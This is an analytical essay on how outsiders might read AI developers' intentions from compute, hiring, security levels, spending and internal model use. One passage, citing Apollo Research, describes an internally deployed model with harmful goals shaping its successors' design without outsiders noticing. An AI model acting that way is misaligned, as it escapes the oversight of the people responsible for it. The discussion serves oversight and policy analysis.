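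Even pretraining loss, a direct measure of how well pretraining went, can mislead about a model's capabilities. It measures how badly the model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly the same, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The index scores come from tests run under varying conditions, so small differences may mean little, but reinforcement learning could clearly improve a model a great deal after pretraining.

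*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Progress on measures of what the models could do did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

Compute still matters, and Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because some algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, the same improvement makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer with more chips may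 therefore get more out of the same idea. A large cluster is still some evidence that its owner can build a strong model, but it is poor evidence of how strong that model would be.

### How developers divide their compute

If a frontier model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a big developer must be using most of its compute for something other than final training runs. A developer with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in a year. One such training run would use less than 2% of that total, and ten would use about 16%. The rest could go to research experiments or customers, or some chips could be idle.

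Developers usually keep these details secret for competitive reasons, though this has begun to change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives two of its figures for the week of July 13–20. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and research done by AI itself took about 12%. Both are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much compute went to customers or to final training runs.

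Even the total compute that developers divide among uses is uncertain. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* describes its estimates of these totals as more tentative than Epoch AI's standard work.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide all their compute among different uses, perhaps every two weeks. A company would log each job's chip time, user, model and data, and sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. An outside auditor would check the result. In their invented examples, a company developing AI at full speed uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers, while a company deliberately holding back uses 20% and 51%. Satellite images of the two companies' data centers might look the same despite their very different plans.

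The proposal depends on honest logs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to misclassify work or move it to computers that aren't counted. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%, even under that pressure.

### What proof of training would show

Suppose an inspector has proof that a site is hosting a very large training run. We can illustrate what this adds with invented numbers. Before seeing the proof, the inspector assigns a 50% probability that the site's main purpose is commercial service, 40% that it is frontier development and 10% that it is a dangerous project. The chance of finding such a run is 20% if the main purpose is commercial service, since a cloud company may rent chips to someone who trains on them, and 90% if it is either of the others.

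The probability of commercial service then falls from 50% to 18%, and frontier development rises from 40% to 65%. The probability of a dangerous project also rises, from 10% to 16%, but only because commercial service has become less likely. Frontier development is still four times as likely as a dangerous project, as it was before the discovery, because a company training a better coding assistant and a government training a model to break into foreign networks could produce the same pattern on the meter.

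Even proof that a site does no training would not show that its owner's intentions are harmless. A government could use the site only for inference, running thousands of copies of an existing model to plan military operations or search for weaknesses in a rival's software. Some military uses also need very little training. For example, Chinese developers trained a satellite-image model on 16 chips, too few to notice in the power draw of a large site.

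To tell frontier development from a dangerous project, an inspector would need to know who ordered the model, what data and tests were used to develop it, and who will be allowed to use it. The operator's logs may contain some of this information, if they are accurate and the operator shares them. The inspector would have to get the rest from the people doing the work.

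## Hiring, secrecy and tighter security

An outsider who can't question a developer's staff can still learn something from who they are, where they used to work and what their employer or government lets them do. There are far fewer reasons to hire a chemical weapons specialist than to build a data center, which can serve almost any purpose. Hiring also tends to happen early, because a project needs people before it can produce anything.

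### Hiring

Job advertisements often name the skills, the team and the location, and sometimes require a security clearance. An observer can search them by keyword, much as McFaul and colleagues searched Chinese military contracts, but a keyword can mislead. In March 2026 the BBC reported that Anthropic was advertising for an expert in chemical weapons and explosives. Anthropic wanted the expert to help stop people from misusing its models to make such weapons. A company secretly building weapons would also need such experts, but it would be much less likely to advertise for them publicly.

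Pay can show what kind of work an employer is planning. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was competing for the same people and may have picked the most striking figure. A company that only wanted to run existing models would have little reason to pay researchers so much, so the offers were good evidence of frontier development. But they were no evidence of a dangerous project, because Meta's latest models had disappointed and it had an obvious commercial reason to catch up. Tencent's appointment of Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist in December 2025 supports a similar conclusion about Tencent.

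Staff transfers can reveal connections between organizations that satellite images can't. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. The Army said they would advise it part-time on adopting new technology. The appointments are evidence of closer ties between AI companies and the military, but they are weak evidence of a secret program because there were only four, all part-time, and they were announced at a public ceremony. It would be more suspicious if dozens of researchers who knew how to train large models left their companies at about the same time and no employer said it had hired them.

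A lack of unusual hiring is only mildly reassuring, because a developer can reassign existing staff and a covert research project may need few people and little equipment.

### Travel restrictions

China has restricted the movements of AI staff more than the United States has. In 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban such visits. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, government agencies were requiring some people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Employers were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that by late September the spouses and children of some AI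 and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Beijing reportedly planned to add more people over time, though it had not imposed a blanket ban.

Separate border rules took effect in China on September 15. The government can now stop citizens from leaving if they break technology import or export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

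The ordinary explanation for the travel limits is that Beijing wants to prevent leaks. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore, and barred two of the company's founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel limits weren't necessarily a response to Manus, but that preventing leaks remained a key goal.

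Travel limits are also much more common in China than in most rich countries. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that they have long applied to senior officials and to state executives with access to confidential information. Bloomberg also lists prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists. Since the limits cover managers of state companies as well as nuclear scientists, they are not specific to weapons work. The US government collecting the passports of OpenAI's researchers would be a much bigger break with routine, and so better evidence that something had changed.

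China's travel restrictions on top AI talent now extend to private firms, which may lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Beijing's willingness to risk losing engineers earlier is decent evidence that it considers their knowledge strategically valuable, but it would value that knowledge whether it wanted a stronger AI industry or a decisive military advantage.

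The names of the people affected would reveal more than the policy does. Officials reportedly choose people based on how important they think each one is to the country, not just on seniority or employer, so an observer with the list could see which companies and specialties the government cared about most.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Georgy Flyorov drew the best-known inference from scientific silence. He was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and in 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign scientific journals and that the scientists who used to write them weren't publishing anything new. He concluded that the West was working on an atomic weapon and had made the research secret, and he wrote to Stalin urging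 the Soviet Union to build its own.

He was right, and his evidence was unusually good. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and scientists normally hurry to publish to get credit. Nobody was selling fission products in 1942, so trade secrecy could not explain the silence. The war could explain some of it, since many physicists had moved to other military work such as radar, but that would more likely have reduced the number of papers than stopped them completely.

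Even so, the silence did not show when a bomb program had begun. American physicists started withholding fission papers in 1940 to keep their results from Germany, well before the United States committed to building a bomb. Flyorov's conclusion would have been premature if someone had drawn it from the missing papers that year.

Another Soviet clue was weaker. A paper on Flyorov's discovery drew no response from American scientists, and some people cite this as one reason the Soviets concluded that America was developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, suggests that the Americans didn't respond because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939. Scientists also ignore many papers for reasons unrelated to politics.

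According to the Wilson Center's introduction to a later letter by Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, Stalin started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943 after prodding from his scientists and intelligence reports of the secret British and American work. Flyorov's inference shows how missing articles can reveal where to look, but the Soviet government also had spies to check it.

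### Reduced publication by AI companies

AI companies have become more secretive too. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months so that competitors could not use them.

Trade secrecy is a much better explanation for AI companies publishing less than it was for fission researchers doing so. These companies sell their models, and a rival that learned a valuable training method could use it within weeks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the US research organization RAND, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of these methods. Losing them could erode a developer's lead and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier for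 others to build, so a responsible company with no hidden purpose has good reason to publish less.

An inference like Flyorov's would need a silence that commerce doesn't explain. A whole group of researchers who stopped publishing, speaking at conferences and contributing to any known product would be more suspicious than one researcher who joined an AI company and stopped publishing, especially if that company soon released a better model. Sudden silence on a subject with military uses and few customers would also be more suspicious than silence about methods for making a chatbot cheaper to run, which companies have an obvious commercial reason to keep secret.

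### Security levels for model weights

A developer's security includes keeping its methods secret and protecting its models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for the training or accepting the developer's restrictions on its use.

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures below it.

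| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Multifactor login, limits on access, standard commercial security products |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access through software that makes copying harder, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defense |
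| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for models in public use, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on hardware suppliers, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited that judgment and gave SL5 as an example of a protection that one company could not achieve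 alone.

Outsiders can see very little of a company's security measures. Satellite images might show fences and guard posts, but not login rules or hardware that limits outgoing data. Companies don't publicly state which security level they have reached, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, had to estimate it. Observers usually learn about tighter security from the company itself or from a leak.

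### Four reasons to tighten security

A developer may tighten security because it fears theft by rivals. In that case, the change should often follow an attack, a leak or a competitor's suspicious success. The developer may instead be following its own safety policy, and outsiders can then check whether the published conditions for an upgrade had been met. It may also have won a government contract, which usually requires cleared staff and separate systems, and there is often a public record of the award. Or it could be concealing a dangerous project.

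Protecting model weights from theft and concealing a project require many of the same security measures. Someone protecting weights wants to keep the contents of a building secret and may be happy to advertise the guards, while someone concealing a project also wants to hide that it exists, who owns it or what it is for. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bombs, had fences and guards, but it also had cover stories and did not appear on maps. False names and front companies would therefore be better evidence of a dangerous project than ordinary security such as fingerprint scanners.

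Anthropic's security upgrade in May 2025 fits the safety-policy explanation well. The company turned on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections were meant to stop capable non-state attackers and included more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Anthropic had published its safety policy in 2023, so outsiders could have predicted that it would tighten security when its models reached roughly this point. They could learn little about the company's intentions from the upgrade, except that Anthropic thought its model might be dangerous in the wrong hands.

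OpenAI's tighter security has more than one plausible explanation. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, moved some technology onto offline computers, installed fingerprint scanners and begun blocking unapproved internet connections. It had reportedly sped up this work after January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on the answers of OpenAI's own models, a technique known as distillation. Fingerprint scanners would not prevent distillation, which only requires access to the public product. The measures make more sense as a response to spies and disloyal employees. Another possible reason is the US defense contract, worth up to $200 million, that OpenAI won in June.

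In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. This makes it more likely that any isolated systems OpenAI has built since then are for government contracts. Such systems would also be evidence of military use, but the agreement itself is much more reliable evidence of that.

### Security designed in from the start

A company can install fingerprint scanners in a few weeks, but it may not be able to secure a finished data center against a hostile state. Harris and Harris (2025) reached this conclusion in *America's Superintelligence Project* after a year of research and more than 100 interviews. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They write that security "can't be bolted on later," and warn that data centers depend on Chinese-made components that could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers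 would take years.

Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of data centers could end up as "stranded assets" because nobody could upgrade them to the necessary level of security. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also describes an attack that Harris and his brother say would cost as little as $20,000 and could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The public version of their work leaves out the details, so outsiders can't check that figure. RAND's less dramatic assessment also implies that upgrading would be hard, since SL5 would mean rethinking how data centers are built and some of the work could take years.

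If they are right, protection designed in from the start is a more informative sign than protection added later. A builder has to choose it years before having anything worth stealing, and accept higher costs, fewer suppliers and a later opening. Almost any company might add security after a scare, but one that pays for resistance to states from the beginning probably expects the site to hold something a state would badly want.

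Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer again starts with a 50% probability of commercial service, 40% of frontier development and 10% of a dangerous project. Added security is common, so the observer expects it at 50% of commercial sites and 80% of the others. Finding it raises the probability of a dangerous project from 10% to only 12%. State-resistant design is rarer, and the observer expects it at 2% of commercial sites, 20% of frontier sites and 40% of dangerous ones. Finding it raises the probability of a dangerous project from 10% to 31%, and of frontier development from 40% to 62%.

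The result depends heavily on the 40% and 20% figures, and it isn't obvious that dangerous projects would be twice as likely as frontier developers to choose such a design, since both would have model weights that rival states wanted to steal. If the true rate were 40% for each, the probability of a dangerous project would rise only to 19%.

Some commercial builders also have good reason to choose such a design. In November 2025 Amazon announced it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for US government agencies, including for secret and top-secret work. Its new data centers will presumably have strong protection from the start because the customers require it. The 2% rate for commercial sites would be much too low for such a company.

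Harris and Harris also give a reason not to infer much from the absence of such protection. They think the leading American companies believe they may be close to superintelligence, yet Perrigo reports that Harris and Harris consider even the Stargate sites probably vulnerable. Former insiders told them that companies had neglected security in favor of speed. A builder racing for a decisive advantage might make the same choice, so an ordinary-looking data center doesn't rule out such a race.

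Developers may not need to fortify a whole site either. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights, and that the SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. One secure building on an ordinary campus might be enough for them, and outsiders could easily miss it. A developer that isolated its entire staff at a remote site would be going well beyond what SL5 requires and risking the loss of engineers who could work somewhere more pleasant, so its decision would need another explanation.

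A developer that expected rivals to treat strong security as a sign of bad intent would have a reason to leave its weights poorly protected, which would make it easier for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous model. A developer with something to hide could also disguise its defenses, so suspicion would fall mainly on those that were open about theirs. And if more companies followed the advice of RAND and Gladstone, strong security would become normal and reveal even less about anyone's aims.

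Strong security can also conflict with inspection, which makes it harder to judge builders by whether they admit inspectors. Spies can learn about a model from a computer's power use, so SL5 includes measures such as adding noise to hide the patterns. The same noise could stop inspectors from detecting training with the power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose. A builder that refuses the meter may therefore be hiding a training run or protecting one from spies. But a meter that takes two readings a second for a whole facility probably reveals much less than a spy would want, so a builder that rejected even that, and offered no other way to check its claims, would deserve more suspicion than one that only had strong security.

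## What spending shows about AI companies' aims

The leading developers say openly what they are trying to build. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can work under human supervision to improve AI. OpenAI says it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years.

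Such statements already make it almost certain that these companies are attempting frontier development, so their spending adds little evidence of that. But executives have reasons to exaggerate, since bold forecasts attract investors and staff. Large purchases might show how much of their forecasts they believe.

### The case that spending reveals belief

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can examine its finances in unusual detail. The revenue figure below comes from The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*. The expenses come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), and the obligations, which are mostly for computing, come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

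| Anthropic | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure expenses, first half of 2026 | 8.9 |
| Obligations due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | 70.7 |
| Obligations through 2030 | 451.6 |
| All obligations, some lasting until 2045 | 900.9 |

Some people argue that this spending shows developers believe very powerful AI is coming soon. Their reasoning is that developers know more than outsiders about what their next models will be able to do, and are committing far more money than their current sales could repay. Developers would do this, the argument goes, only if they expected much larger sales within a few years, and only AI far more powerful than today's could bring in that much.

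OpenAI acknowledges, in a statement of principles quoted in Agent Phenomenology's *Observatory*, that some things it does "look weird," including "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small." Investors seem to be making a similar bet on future revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would require $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, or about 11 to 14 times its annual rate in the first half of 2026.

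Observers should check how firm totals like these are before drawing conclusions from them. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, used Anthropic's deals to project that the company's capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10–15 billion a year, so 30 GW would cost $300–450 billion a year. But Anthropic's obligations through 2030 average only about $106 billion a year, enough for 7 to 11 GW. Much of the projected capacity must therefore arrive late in the decade or still lack a firm contract.

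The most informative spending commitments are those a company can't back out of. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. This is certainly a serious bet, but it may not be a bet on very powerful AI. Demand for existing products, fear of competitors, or financing that leaves much of the risk with someone else could also explain it.

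### Demand for existing products

Anthropic's revenue was about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, according to figures from Amodei in The Decoder. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure expenses were only about 55% of its revenue, and its operations brought in more cash than they used. The Culled Criterion also reports an $80.7 billion net loss for those six months, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares, rather than spending.

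The $70.7 billion due over the following year is about twice Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue. Anthropic could cover it if revenue tripled, which would be much slower than its previous tenfold growth. Selling better coding assistants and similar products to more customers would justify those purchases, even without superintelligence.

Existing demand explains the later obligations less convincingly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave while its compute bills are fixed. A company that signs such contracts must expect demand to last and grow, and it may already be assuming much more capable models in its forecast. Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions of dollars before 2030, and he expected the "country of geniuses" to speed this up. For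 Anthropic, then, expecting strong future demand partly means expecting very powerful AI, so the two explanations overlap.

### Fear of competitors

A company might also expand because its rivals are expanding. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year, and adding capacity costs $5 billion. If only one expands, it takes customers from the other and earns $18 billion, or $13 billion after paying for the expansion, while its rival earns $2 billion. If both expand, they split the market as before and each makes $5 billion after the expense. Each company therefore makes more by expanding, whether or not its rival does, so both expand and end up with half their original profit, even if neither expects a new kind of AI.

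Amodei gave Patel a similar reason for continuing to train new models, saying that a developer that only served its existing ones would fall behind and lose its customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, describes Anthropic as struggling to balance its founding concern for safety with commercial pressure.

A developer driven mainly by competition should slow its buildup if its rivals slow theirs, while one that believes it is close to very powerful AI might speed up to take the lead. Outsiders can't use this difference to tell the two apart while all the big developers are expanding.

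### Who would bear the loss

How a company finances an investment affects how much the investment shows about its beliefs. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will earn $20 billion if demand is strong or $4 billion if it is weak. A company that uses only its own money must think the chance of strong demand is above 37.5% to expect a profit.

Now suppose the builder puts in $2 billion and borrows the other $8 billion, promising to repay $9 billion. If demand is weak, the lender can take the $4 billion the data center earns but has no claim on the rest of the company. The builder stands to gain $9 billion by risking $2 billion, so it needs only an 18% chance of strong demand to break even, while the lender needs an 80% chance. The decision to build is therefore weaker evidence of the builder's confidence in demand than if it had funded the whole project itself, but the loan is evidence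 of the lender's confidence.

If a chip supplier agrees to cover $3 billion of the lender's loss, the lender needs only a 50% chance. The supplier might agree just to sell its chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a similar reported deal, with about $35.5 billion of notes meant to stay off the balance sheet. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would support the senior notes if the assets behind them were worth too little. As of June 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

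The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 shows why an observer should follow the financing as well as the construction. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-center construction.

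If AI developers slow data center construction after their share prices fall, that is weak evidence that they have lowered their expectations for AI, because the fall also makes raising money more expensive. A company worth $200 billion can raise $10 billion by selling 5% of itself, but if its value falls by a quarter, it has to sell 6.7%. Lenders may also charge more, and an increase in interest from 7% to 10% on an $8 billion loan would add $240 million a year. Some data centers would then no longer be worth building, even if developers expected the same progress in AI as before. A company that kept building mostly with its own money after its shares fell would reveal more about its beliefs than one that built when financing was cheap.

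Because these other explanations are available, large spending commitments are only modest evidence that a developer believes very powerful AI is imminent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of developers with that belief would make such commitments, as would 60% of developers who expected steadier progress. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that a developer held the belief should raise that estimate only to 57% after seeing the developer make a large commitment.

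### Buying cautiously despite high expectations

In early 2026, Patel saw the opposite puzzle at Anthropic and questioned why Amodei wasn't buying as much compute as he could if he really expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Fortune's report on the interview (2026) also described Anthropic's plans as cautious compared with those of the largest cloud companies, which were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

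Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in revenue. A new medicine, for example, still has to go through trials, approval and manufacturing after AI helps discover it. He thought the delay between very powerful AI and trillions of dollars in revenue might be one or two years, or conceivably five. But a developer has to order data centers a year or two before it needs them.

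He illustrated the problem with Anthropic's own growth. Annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year from then on, or $5 trillion over five years. But he said the company would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion, and that being off by only a year would be enough to destroy it.

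A smaller example shows how a confident company could reasonably hold back. Suppose it can buy either $100 billion or $40 billion of compute for next year, and each dollar of compute can support $1.50 of sales. It thinks there is an 80% chance that demand will arrive on time and use all the compute it buys. Otherwise, demand will be a year late and sales will be only $30 billion. It has $30 billion in reserve.

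| | Demand on time (80%) | Demand a year late (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy $100 billion** | $50 billion profit | $70 billion loss, bankruptcy | $26 billion profit |
| **Buy $40 billion** | $20 billion profit | $10 billion loss, survival | $14 billion profit |

The larger purchase earns $12 billion more profit on average that year, but it has a 20% chance of destroying the company. If the company expects its future to be worth $500 billion, that risk costs it $100 billion on average. It should therefore buy the smaller amount, even though it thinks the rapid forecast is four times as likely as the slow one.

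Patel was not fully convinced. He argued that if the geniuses were as able as Amodei said, they could start their own companies or work on better AI, so a developer wouldn't have to wait for other businesses to adopt them. He thought Anthropic's purchases would make just as much sense for someone who expected trillions of dollars in value to be ten years away. Amodei replied that the extra benefit of spending $1 trillion a year rather than $300 billion was not worth the risk of bankruptcy, and that Anthropic was already buying about as much as the biggest developers. His explanation is sound economics, but it is also convenient for him because it made Anthropic look prudent and let him criticize unnamed competitors that he suspected had not "written down the spreadsheet."

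Modest compute purchases are weak evidence of modest aims. If 60% of developers that expect very powerful AI soon would buy cautiously, and 90% of other developers would too, an observer who sees a developer buy cautiously should lower the probability that it expects such AI only from 50% to 40%. A developer may also need less compute than outsiders assume, as Kaplan's figures for training Claude models suggest.

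Anthropic's later commitments don't necessarily mean Amodei changed his mind about the risk. He had said a careful company might support hundreds of billions of dollars in compute, not trillions, and the $900.9 billion is spread over almost two decades. Anthropic's sales had also grown quickly in the meantime.

### Owners, renters and users

SpaceX disclosed in its IPO filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The capacity is at the original Colossus in Memphis, which was built by SpaceX's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Anyone who still used that site to measure xAI's ambitions would be attributing Anthropic's compute to xAI.

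Owning a data center and renting one suggest different intentions. SpaceX's investment may show only that it expects to find tenants or to need the machines itself later. Anthropic's rent is better evidence that it wants compute now, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is not firmly committed to paying $15 billion a year through 2029. Anthropic's researchers might train a model on the chips, or its customers might use them to write software, and neither company's spending shows which.

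Confusing these roles can also lead to counting the same evidence twice. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and is also one of its main suppliers. It accounts for at least $121.3 billion of the firm commitments that Sean describes. If Google builds a data center for Anthropic, Google's construction spending and Anthropic's contract are two records of the same capacity, so they don't show that two companies independently decided to build more powerful AI.

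Some of these distinctions may become easier to make. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. An observer would still need to know how much of the capacity Anthropic sold and how much it kept.

### Compute kept for internal use

A developer that uses chips for its own research gives up the revenue it could have earned by selling access to them. Compute kept from paying customers is therefore a better sign of frontier development than total spending, as long as customers want it.

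Amodei explained why that condition matters. In his simplified example, a developer buys $100 billion of compute and plans to use half for customers and half for research. The half for customers brings in $150 billion, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. But it has to buy the compute before it knows the demand. If customers need only $30 billion of compute, sales fall to $90 billion, the company loses $10 billion, and $70 billion of compute is left for research. Research's share has then risen from 50% to 70% because of weak sales, even though the company's aims haven't changed. An observer would learn more about a company's aims if it turned customers away to keep its chips for research.

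A developer can also keep a model for internal deployment, which means using it within the company, often before anyone outside can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that studies AI risks, argued that companies would probably use their most advanced systems internally first. They were most concerned about companies using the systems to automate AI research. A model with harmful goals could then influence the design of its successors, and a company could gain a great deal of power without outsiders noticing. Outsiders have so far judged progress largely from released models, so they would have much less evidence if companies kept their best models internal.

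OpenAI has published some figures that outsiders would otherwise lack. Tunguz notes that the median researcher's use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) cost $14 a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 in mid-August. By October it was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI based these amounts on its customer prices, so its real costs are presumably lower. Agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

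Agents were also completing a larger share of their tasks without help. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Results also varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

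These figures are good evidence that OpenAI is seriously pursuing its goal for March 2028, because it is using agents for the work it says it wants to automate. They are weaker evidence that it will meet the date. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and in September the company reported that high-level planning accounted for only a tiny share of what its agents wrote. Running time is also a poor measure of quality, and some researchers complained about poor judgment and "AI slop."

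Anthropic reported a similar change using a different measure. Its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind that figure. The outside evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. METR's finding did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

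An outsider could easily miss such a change in the spending totals. If 2,000 researchers each used $2,400 of AI every day for a year, the bill would be about $1.75 billion at list prices. That is a tenth of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The average would be higher than the median, since Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 a day. Even so, agents could transform a company's research without obviously increasing its spending. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the companies' disclosures, and a developer with something to hide could stop making them.

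Internal use also has innocent explanations. Developers have their own staff test new models, and they may hold a model back because it is dangerous. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, which was very good at finding security flaws, and Amodei said this had hurt the company commercially. Heavy internal use therefore suggests frontier development rather than commercial service, but it is only weak evidence of a dangerous project.

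### Altman and Brockman's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

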